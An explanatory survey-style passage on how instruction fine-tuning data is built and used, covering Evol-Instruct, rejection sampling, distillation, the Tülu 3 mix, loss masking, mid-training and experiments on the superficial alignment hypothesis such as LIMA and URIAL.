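Models left to invent instructions tend to produce easy ones. To get harder ones, developers can have a model rewrite existing instructions, for example by adding a condition or requiring more steps. "Write a function that sorts a list of dates" might become a request to sort dates in three different formats and report any that are invalid. A model then answers the new version. This approach became known as Evol-Instruct, and Tülu 3's training data includes 107,276 coding tasks from a dataset built this way. The rewriting model need not be the largest available, and *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that smaller models do it better.

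Rewriting can also produce impossible or self-contradictory tasks, so it helps if a program can check the answers. One prompt in that paper asks for 50 instructions about the format of a response, and a short Python program must be able to check whether a response follows each one. The prompt rules out requests such as "Respond with a metaphor in every sentence", because no simple program can check whether a response complies.

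With a check in place, developers can sample several answers to the same question and train only on those that pass, a method called rejection sampling. Suppose a model solves a maths problem 30% of the time. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. If the model solves the problem only 1% of the time, the chance is under 8%. The method can therefore collect mostly correct answers from an unreliable model, but they come disproportionately from problems the model can already solve. A check on the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that reaches the correct result.

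OpenAI applied the same idea with human checking when it used outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Lambert (2026) notes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that DeepSeek-R1's training included a round of supervised fine-tuning on answers selected by rejection sampling.

A program can also check invented questions. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on answering educational questions, started with data that included only five open-ended logic questions. The team had a stronger model write more, each with an answer, and kept those whose answers passed a check by Z3, an automated logic solver. Another strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then wrote the reasoning that the smaller model was trained to reproduce.

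### What a model gains from copied answers

Training a model on a stronger model's answers is a form of distillation, and it reliably transfers style. Alpaca gave shorter answers than ChatGPT because it was trained on short answers from text-davinci-003. Distillation can also transfer the stronger model's identity, so that the trained model might say it was made by another developer. To prevent this, Lambert and colleagues removed answers that contained information about models or their developers.

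Skill transfers less evenly. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same data, in which GPT-4o had written many of the maths solutions. They tested them on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH:

| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 Math 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 91.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
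| MATH | 31.5 | 53.7 | 49.4 | 56.4 |

All four models learned from the same answers, so the differences of up to 25 points in their MATH scores must come from pretraining and size. Qwen 2.5 Math, whose pretraining included extra mathematics, scored higher than a Llama model ten times its size. The comparison lacks scores from before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much each model gained.

Copied answers did improve Llama 3.1 8B's maths scores. When the team left the maths data out of the mix, the model scored 64.1 instead of 76.2 on GSM8K and 23.5 instead of 31.5 on MATH. The copied solutions therefore added 8 points on MATH, while replacing the base model with Qwen 2.5 Math added 25.

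Factual accuracy may even fall. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions, dropped as Lambert and colleagues used more of their data. One possible explanation is that a small model learns to imitate confident answers even when it lacks the facts to answer correctly, but the team did not test this.

By 2026, the stronger model used for distillation is often one of the developer's own. Lambert describes recipes in which developers first train separate specialist models, for instance in coding or mathematics, and then combine their skills in a single student model. In this newer kind of distillation, the student generates its own answers and learns from a training signal supplied by the specialists instead of from fixed target texts.

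### The Tülu 3 mix

Lambert and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published every dataset behind Tülu 3, which makes it one of the best-documented examples of the whole process. They started with more than 23 million prompts and selected 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning:

| Purpose | Main sources | Examples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | New problems by GPT-4o, two public collections | 334,252 | 36% |
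| Coding | Evol-Instruct tasks, new Python problems | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant | 116,872 | 12% |
| Safety and refusals | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge | FLAN, scientific papers, tables | 104,982 | 11% |
| Other languages | Aya | 100,000 | 11% |
| Exact instructions | New tasks by GPT-4o | 29,980 | 3% |

WildChat consists of real users' conversations with OpenAI's models, and the team used only those with GPT-4. No Robots and OpenAssistant, the two human-written chat collections, supplied fewer than 17,000 examples, or under 2% of the mix. Rewritten public datasets, which had made up all of FLAN's training data in 2021, were about a tenth of the mix.

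The team kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them. If answers were missing or came from a weaker model, GPT-4o usually wrote new ones. The team also rejected some datasets for legal reasons, including ShareGPT, a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted without agreeing to their use in training.

A model asked for thousands of maths problems soon starts to repeat itself. To get more variety, the team gave each request a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, from a set of about 250,000. GPT-4o then wrote a problem to suit that person, followed by a solution, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python solutions.

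#### Removing test questions

Public datasets often contain questions from the benchmarks that developers use to test models. To find them, the team looked for sequences of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a test question and a training prompt. The team counted a question as leaked if the sequences it shared with a single training prompt covered more than half of its tokens.

If more than 2% of a benchmark's questions had leaked into a dataset, the team removed the whole dataset or, where that would have hurt the model too much, just the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of the examples in one collection of maths problems this way.

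The method catches a maths problem copied with different numbers but can miss a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, which can in principle detect paraphrases, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic.

#### Leaving out one part at a time

The team retrained the 8-billion-weight model without each part in turn to see what that part contributed. IFEval tests whether a response obeys exact instructions, such as to write a certain number of paragraphs. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's open-ended responses to those of a reference model.

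| Training data | Average | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full mix | 60.1 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona-based data | 58.6 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Each kind of data mainly affected the skill it was meant for. The changes in the average are small, but retraining this model with different random seeds moved the average only between 59.8 and 60.1. With 70 billion weights, the seed alone shifted results by up to 2.6 points, so an experiment like this would need several runs at that size.

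The 19-point drop on IFEval needs careful interpretation because GPT-4o had written the persona-based instructions to cover 25 types of constraint taken from IFEval. The model therefore practised the kinds of instruction in the test, even if it never saw the test questions. The evidence that the persona-based maths problems helped is weaker. The team lists GSM8K among the tests they improved, but the model scored 76.8 without the persona-based data and 76.2 with it.

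Ai2 revised its instruction data for its next models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team kept existing prompts but replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. It also added examples of calling tools.

### Open datasets in 2026

Open collections have since become far larger. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron data as the largest, with more than 40 million examples, over 40 times as many as in Tülu 3's mix. According to *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), developers now process about as much data across all the stages after pretraining as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3.

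Very little instruction data was already available on the web. Hall (2026) argues in *There is no posttraining data commons* that pretraining could draw on decades of text that people had written for other reasons. Later training needs tasks, and nobody had built a comparable public collection of them.

The tasks have also changed. NVIDIA's Nemotron-SFT-Agentic-v2 and Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v3.5, both from 2026, consist largely of trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. In a customer-service example, the assistant might look up a booking, read the result, ask the customer to confirm a change and then make it. *TrajLong* (2026), which used both datasets, reports 707,052 examples of tool calling and 278,880 customer-service conversations. Long tasks are much rarer, with 5,968 web searches and 5,115 software projects.

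An earlier NVIDIA set for software engineering still consisted of questions and answers. According to *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the prompt contained a bug report and the relevant code, and the target was a list of files to edit, a fix or a test. In the newer set, the model learns from the whole process of changing the code, tests and documentation. The training texts are correspondingly longer. Tülu 3 allowed at most 4,096 tokens per example, while *TrajLong* packed its data into sequences of up to 131,072 tokens.

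Trajectories need their own kinds of filtering. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) drew 15,001 public trajectories from several collections. Its cleaned version of the data omits 1,751 that contained stock refusals and limits the share of examples in which the assistant's first response calls no tool. A model trained on too many examples of either kind could learn to decline tasks it has the tools to do.

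One of the newest open datasets, arete-data-pairs, is mainly meant to change a model's values. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (6 November 2026) presents it as the data for training Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values". Nous Research measured the change with 803 prompts in seven categories of values. Most instruction data also carries values, if only through the models that wrote the answers.

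## 2021 to 2026: How the fine-tuning run differs from pretraining

Much of a fine-tuning run is the same as pretraining, continued on conversations that the developer has turned into strings of text. The model has the same architecture and still predicts the next token, and gradient descent still updates the weights after every batch. Ai2 uses the same training code for both stages of its Olmo models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that was also fine-tuned with the same optimiser as in pretraining. The usual differences are which tokens count towards the loss, how large the gradient steps are and how much text the model sees.

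### The loss mask

In pretraining, every token is a target. In instruction fine-tuning, developers usually count only the tokens of the response. They do this with a loss mask, which gives each token a value mₜ: 1 if it belongs to a response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. The loss becomes:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | preceding tokens) / Σ mₜ

Both sums run over the whole string, so the denominator is the number of response tokens. Setting every mₜ to 1 gives the pretraining loss.

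Suppose the prompt is "Capital of Peru?" and the response is "Lima", followed by the token that ends a message. Leaving out the other template markers, and with invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability | −log of the probability | mₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Peru | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| ? | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |
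| Lima | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1 |
| (message end) | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1 |

The masked loss is (0.92 + 1.39) / 2, or about 1.15. Without the mask it would be 2.69, and 86% of the total would come from the prompt. The model could never learn to eliminate most of the prompt's share, because nothing before "Peru" indicates which country the user has in mind. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes all the assistant's messages and only those.

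The model still reads the prompt tokens that the mask excludes from the loss. When it predicts "Lima", its attention layers use the keys and values computed at "Peru", so the backward pass from "Lima" reaches the matrices that produced them. Training can therefore change how the model processes a question without training it to write one. The method in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) likewise drops some response tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text, so gradients from later tokens still pass through them.

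Dividing by the number of response tokens in a batch also gives long answers more weight. A 500-token answer has 250 times as much influence on the average as a two-token answer in the same batch, such as "Lima" and its end token.

### Whether to train on the prompt as well

Masking prompt tokens is a convention, and for years hardly anyone tested it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to let customers give prompt tokens a small weight in the loss. The default was 0.01, compared with 0 under a strict mask. OpenAI's documentation suggested that this could stabilise training when answers were short. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024.

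That month Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. They tried ten values of the setting between 0 and 1 on three versions of the Alpaca data. In two versions, the answers were several times as long as the prompts, and the setting had no significant effect. This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because their statistical model fitted these results poorly. For the third version, they reversed long-answer examples, so that the model received the answer and had to produce the instruction. These targets averaged 15 tokens, and the setting clearly mattered. The fitted curve peaked at a setting of about 0.24.

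The best value depended on the test. On several multiple-choice and short-answer tests, a small value was best but improved scores by less than two percentage points. On two tests of longer responses, a value close to 1 was best and improved scores by around 20 points.

Small values made the training loss less stable, which contradicts OpenAI's explanation. Values from roughly 0.0005 to 0.1 kept the fine-tuned weights closer to the pretrained ones. That may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because 0.24 lies outside this range.

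Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, removed the mask from everything in the prompt except the template markers. The table shows results for four of the seven datasets they used to train Llama 2 7B. AlpacaEval here is the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003. The last two columns show averages over 18 standard language tests.

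| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval, masked | AlpacaEval, unmasked | 18 tests, masked | 18 tests, unmasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMA, a small curated set | 1,030 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Selection from Dolly | 9,229 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| FLAN and Dolly, chosen to suit MMLU | 13,533 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| FLAN and Dolly, chosen to suit reasoning tests | 13,533 | 36.2 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 49.2 |

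The paper's abstract reports a gain of over 100% in the best case, which is the third row, where the score rose from very low to low. The base model averaged 49.3 on the 18 tests, higher than any of the masked models, so much of that improvement came from avoiding damage that fine-tuning would otherwise have caused.

Unmasking helped most when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. After training on LIMA, the unmasked model had a higher loss than the masked one on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). They also tried keeping the mask and penalising KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. With the Dolly selection, this restored the average on the 18 tests to 49.3, but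 the model hardly learned to follow instructions. They do not propose unmasking as a general replacement for the usual loss.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, multiplied the loss on prompt tokens and response tokens by separate factors, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They fine-tuned five models with 1 to 8 billion weights on three datasets: LIMA, a cleaned Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from an earlier Tülu mix. Testing 35 settings on each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset produced 525 fine-tuned models. The standard mask, which counts only the loss on response tokens, never had the highest average score across five benchmarks. The best setting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms.

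Both results are weaker than they sound. If all 35 settings were equally good and chance decided the ranking, the standard mask would still have about a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 contests. The team also picked each winner using the same benchmark scores it reported, which favours lucky runs. More than half of the gains were under 3%. Six gains above 10% raise the average considerably, the largest being Mistral-7B's rise from 53.2 to 64.0 on the Alpaca data. That run gave each prompt token a weight of 0.6 and each response token a weight of 0.4.

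Chatterjee and colleagues also trained all the models again on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which gives some idea of how much the choice of winners matters. The settings that had won before this stage now beat the standard mask by 2.44% on average. Picking new winners afterwards raised the figure to about 8%. The smaller number is probably the better guide to what a developer could expect.

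Their results also conflict with the earlier advice to count the prompt when answers are short. Across their three datasets, the best value for prompt tokens tended to be higher where answers were longer relative to prompts. But they report a rank correlation of only 0.5, the lowest positive value possible for three datasets without ties.

Other results show that the mask separates prompts from responses less cleanly than the formula suggests. After standard masked training, the models gave lower probabilities to the training prompts than their base models had, although no prompt token counted towards the loss. This can happen because the same weights predict both prompts and responses. Training with the loss on only the Tülu prompts also improved the models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval.

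In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), masking also did slightly worse, averaging 38.7 against 39.4 without it. The comparison used a single pair of runs, and the starting model had already been instruction fine-tuned.

Masking prompt tokens is still common. The October 2026 training runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), based on the small open model OLMo 2 1B, compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens. Whether to mask prompts may matter less for models that write long chains of reasoning, because training on prompts helped most clearly when answers were short.

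Recent research has begun to weight tokens within the response unequally. *PriFT* (2026) lists several such methods, which differ in which tokens they emphasise. Some give more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, to avoid harmful updates, while another emphasises positions where the model is uncertain. In the formula, mₜ can then take a range of values instead of only 0 or 1.

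### The two runs in numbers

FLAN is an early example of how small the fine-tuning run can be. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens in all. The pretraining corpus had 2.49 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning used roughly 0.01% as much text, assuming pretraining went through the corpus about once. The fine-tuning took around 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

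*Olmo 3* is the best-documented model for a recent comparison, as its developers published the data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a related model, adds some fine-tuning figures. The table shows which model each number comes from.

| | Pretraining | Instruction fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Mostly web pages, academic papers and code | Requests with responses |
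| Tokens that count | All | Usually only the response |
| Tokens processed, FLAN | 2.49 trillion | 246 million |
| Tokens processed, Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 45.4 billion (reasoning version) |
| Highest learning rate, Mellum2 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Passes over the data | 1 (Olmo 3 7B) | 2 (Olmo Hybrid 7B), 3 (Mellum2) |
| Computing time, Olmo 3 32B | About 977,000 GPU-hours | About 9,200 GPU-hours per run |

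The fine-tuning token counts include prompts, even where the mask leaves them out of the loss.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work well, which is a reason to take small steps. It also takes far fewer steps than pretraining. Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining took about 1.4 million steps, while fine-tuning for the non-reasoning version of Olmo Hybrid 7B took about 3,400. Taking fewer steps and taking smaller ones both limit how far the weights can move.

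According to Ai2, the main pretraining of Olmo 3 32B ran for 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and then 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. A fine-tuning run took 36 hours on 256 processors, which works out to a little under 1% as much computing time. Runs of this size are practical to repeat, and Ai2 made four at once with different learning rates to find the best. Together, the four used almost 4% as much computing time as the main pretraining.

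Fine-tuning has also grown much faster than pretraining. It accounted for about 0.8% of the training tokens for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, nearly 80 times its share for FLAN. Much of the growth comes from long chains of reasoning. Olmo Hybrid's reasoning dataset has only about a third more examples than its ordinary instruction dataset, but 14 times as many tokens.

### Instruction data before fine-tuning

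The "Data" row in the table is no longer a clean division, because developers now put requests and responses into earlier stages as well.

Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested adding instruction data from the start of pretraining in *Instruction Pre-Training*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to read a document and write questions or tasks about it, with answers, and used it to add 200 million such pairs to a fifth of the documents in a 100-billion-token web corpus. They pretrained new models on the result with the ordinary loss on every token. The 500-million-weight model averaged 46.6 over nine benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for a model of the same size pretrained on the same number of tokens of plain text. At 1.3 billion weights, the averages were 49.7 and 48.6. The smaller model also improved faster on MMLU during later ordinary instruction fine-tuning.

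In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) left out the plain documents. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched these to web documents that could fill the gaps and supply an answer. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. A 1.8-billion-weight model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens of these query-answer pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of questions from existing benchmarks. The same architecture trained on the original documents scored 24.0%.

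This comparison favours the new method because it tests how well the models respond to requests, which ordinary pretraining doesn't train for. Developers would normally fine-tune the second model before using it. But a model trained on another collection of generated questions and answers reached only 27.1%, so the question-and-answer format doesn't explain the whole gain. Patel and colleagues concede that ordinary pretraining is probably still better for predicting ordinary text. Their method also depends on earlier instruction fine-tuning, because an instruct model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced examples for the smaller models that built the dataset.

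More commonly, developers add instruction data in mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining run and fine-tuning. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens of selected web text, mathematics, code, questions with answers, instructions and reasoning traces. Ai2 included the instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later stages. Some of the material came from the FLAN collection, so datasets that researchers had rewritten for fine-tuning in 2021 are now used to train a base model.

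Ai2 ran mid-training with and without the instructions and reasoning traces, using the same number of tokens each time. Including them raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Its scores on all the other groups of tests rose too.

Ai2 did reserve the chat template's special tokens for fine-tuning. In a small trial with Tülu 3's instruction data, a model that had seen these tokens in mid-training began to produce them in its answers. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.0. Ai2 removed the whole template from the mid-training data and separated the parts of each example with line breaks.

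### What "base" means for a recent model

The pretraining text of LaMDA-PT, the base model behind FLAN, consisted of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. If that text contained requests with answers, people had written them for purposes other than training a model. Olmo 3 Base has also not been fine-tuned, but its developers trained it on billions of tokens chosen to teach tasks and reasoning. "Base" now means that the developer has not yet fine-tuned the model, and it no longer implies that the model has seen only ordinary documents.

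If a recent base model follows an instruction, it may have learned to do so from instruction data in mid-training, so the result doesn't show that plain text was enough to teach it. Comparing the base model with its instruct version also understates what instruction data contributed overall, because the base model had already been trained on some of it.

Mid-training can be much larger than everything that follows it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion different tokens afterwards. If instructions made up 1.2% of the middle stages, those stages would have contained as much instruction text as all the later training.

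Researchers using Olmo 3 can avoid the problem by starting from the version saved before mid-training, which Ai2 has released. Many other developers publish a base model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much instruction training the model has already had.

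## Since 2023: How much instruction fine-tuning adds to the pretrained model

In May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) directly tested OpenAI's suggestion that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities a model already has, and named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost everything it knows and can do in pretraining. On this view, alignment, meaning instruction fine-tuning and any reinforcement learning after it, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". That is, pretraining covers many kinds of text, and alignment picks out the kind an assistant writes. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

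### A thousand examples

The team, mostly at Meta, collected exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They wanted varied requests but answers in a uniform style. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The team wrote another 200 themselves, usually acknowledging the question before answering it, and took the other 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

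They fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on this set with the ordinary supervised loss. Crowdworkers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with other models' answers.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or judged equal |
| --- | --- |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The percentages count ties as wins for LIMA, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

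In experiments with a 7-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

None of LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples had more than one exchange, and the model went wrong within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and trained again from the base model, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations are surely too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

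These results are all based on which answers people or ChatGPT liked, mostly on open-ended requests. The team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves. The results show that this kind of behaviour needs little data, but not whether more training could teach the model something new.

### Three examples in a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a style, a good prompt might do the same without changing the weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first compared the outputs of base and tuned models. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

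The token that Llama 2 7B Chat chose was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens on which the models differed mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. Llama 2 7B Chat had also gone through reinforcement learning, but two models with only supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

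This comparison overstates how closely the base model would match the tuned model on its own, because at every position it continues text that the tuned model has written. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the base model would produce the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since the two models differ most at the start of an answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it can be very hard to work out which of the remaining moves to change, and how.

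Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, called URIAL. It contains a general description of a helpful and responsible assistant, followed by three example questions with answers. The answers open warmly, list numbered points where that suits the question, and end with a summary. One answer, to a question about how best to torture a friend who stole money, combines sympathy, practical advice and a warning.

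OpenAI's models rated the answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

| Base model | Request only | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Plain examples in the prompt raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18, so most of the gain came from the restyled answers and the description of the assistant. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still require fine-tuning.

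### Where the prompt falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models, including the base version of GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the nine.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, instruct model | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, instruct model |
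| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the instruct model on the first answer only in the first two rows, whose models Lin and colleagues had used. On the second answer, it scored lower in all nine cases. One reason is that URIAL's examples each contain only one exchange. Extending them to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the instruct model's 7.73.

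Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success depended on how the program picks tokens. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. When the program chose tokens more randomly, the base model without examples did much worse, while the instruct model hardly changed. So part of tuning's effect is to make the model more reliable. A base model's most probable continuation may be a decent answer, but the model still gives bad answers a good deal of probability.

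These instruct models had often gone through reinforcement learning as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate instruction fine-tuning. A fairer test compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, taken from a high-quality set of 4,000. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples. Prompting then stopped improving, while fine-tuning improved all the way to 4,000. With Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions with both models, although the examples used for both methods had only one exchange each.

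Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to smaller models and to French, Spanish and Basque. They used the same requests as Lin and colleagues, translating them where necessary, and left safety out of the average.

| Model and language | URIAL | Instruct model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 2.70 | 4.20 |
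| EuroLLM 9B, English | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 2.96 | 3.28 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 3.99 | 4.57 |

In both families the gap was wider for the small model. With URIAL, the small Llama also produced endless text or irrelevant code in 13.4% of its answers.

The finding about languages does not hold for every model. EuroLLM 9B's gap was 0.02 in English, 0.36 in Spanish and 0.32 in French. Spanish and French each made up about 6% of its training data. But Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of about 0.7 in all three languages. Latxa, which is Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, had a slightly smaller gap.

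The EuroLLM rows may be the most informative about instruction fine-tuning itself, because EuroLLM's instruct models, unlike Llama's, were not later trained on preferences. In English, prompting the larger pretrained EuroLLM model with a description and three examples worked almost as well as fine-tuning it.

### Fine-tuning without instructions

Prompts like URIAL are designed to make a model act as an assistant, but Hewitt and colleagues got similar behaviour from training that was not designed to do so. They deleted the requests from LIMA's examples and fine-tuned two base models on the answers alone. They also fine-tuned the models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem with a given title. A language model then judged each model's answers to general requests against those of the same base model fine-tuned normally on LIMA. A score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

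| Fine-tuned on | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone cannot directly teach a model which answer belongs to which request, but the base models had already learned this. Base Llama 2 gave the correct answer to a request a higher probability than a random answer to another request 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the tuned version. However, the base model gives other text, such as a second request, a higher probability than either answer. Making answer-like text more probable in general can therefore be enough to make the model produce the right answer.

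Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. When they gave Mistral 7B v0.2 URIAL's three example answers without the questions, it scored 6.94 on first answers, almost the same as with the full examples. When they paired each example answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04.

The results for the narrow tasks are more surprising. The models trained on poems or maths problems gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions, even though a poem is the wrong form for most answers. The maths model still ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. The chess model was the exception and replied to almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because games begin with so few different moves.

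They went on to replace training with three rules written by hand. The first slowly raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular words and symbols, and the third penalises tokens that the answer already contains. For each possible next token *w*, the rules add up to a score r(w), and the new probability is:

p(w) = p_base(w) × e^r(w) / Z

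Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the end token had a base probability of 2%, and the rules gave it a score of 4 and every other token a score of 0, its new probability would be about 53%.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after fine-tuning on the best of the narrow tasks. Removing any one rule lowered the figure to between 10% and 16%. The comparisons were against a small model fine-tuned on a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues called only one of their three printed sample answers really good. The experiment shows that a small change can make a base model give an answer and stop, which is easier than making it answer well.

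Llama 2's pretraining data is not public and may have included instructions. OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any, gave much the same results.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

The evidence so far comes mostly from general requests and judges' preferences. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead studied tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of solving mathematics problems, coding, following exact instructions or answering multi-step questions.

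Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of training examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. Scores were still rising when the training data ran out, though they must level off eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

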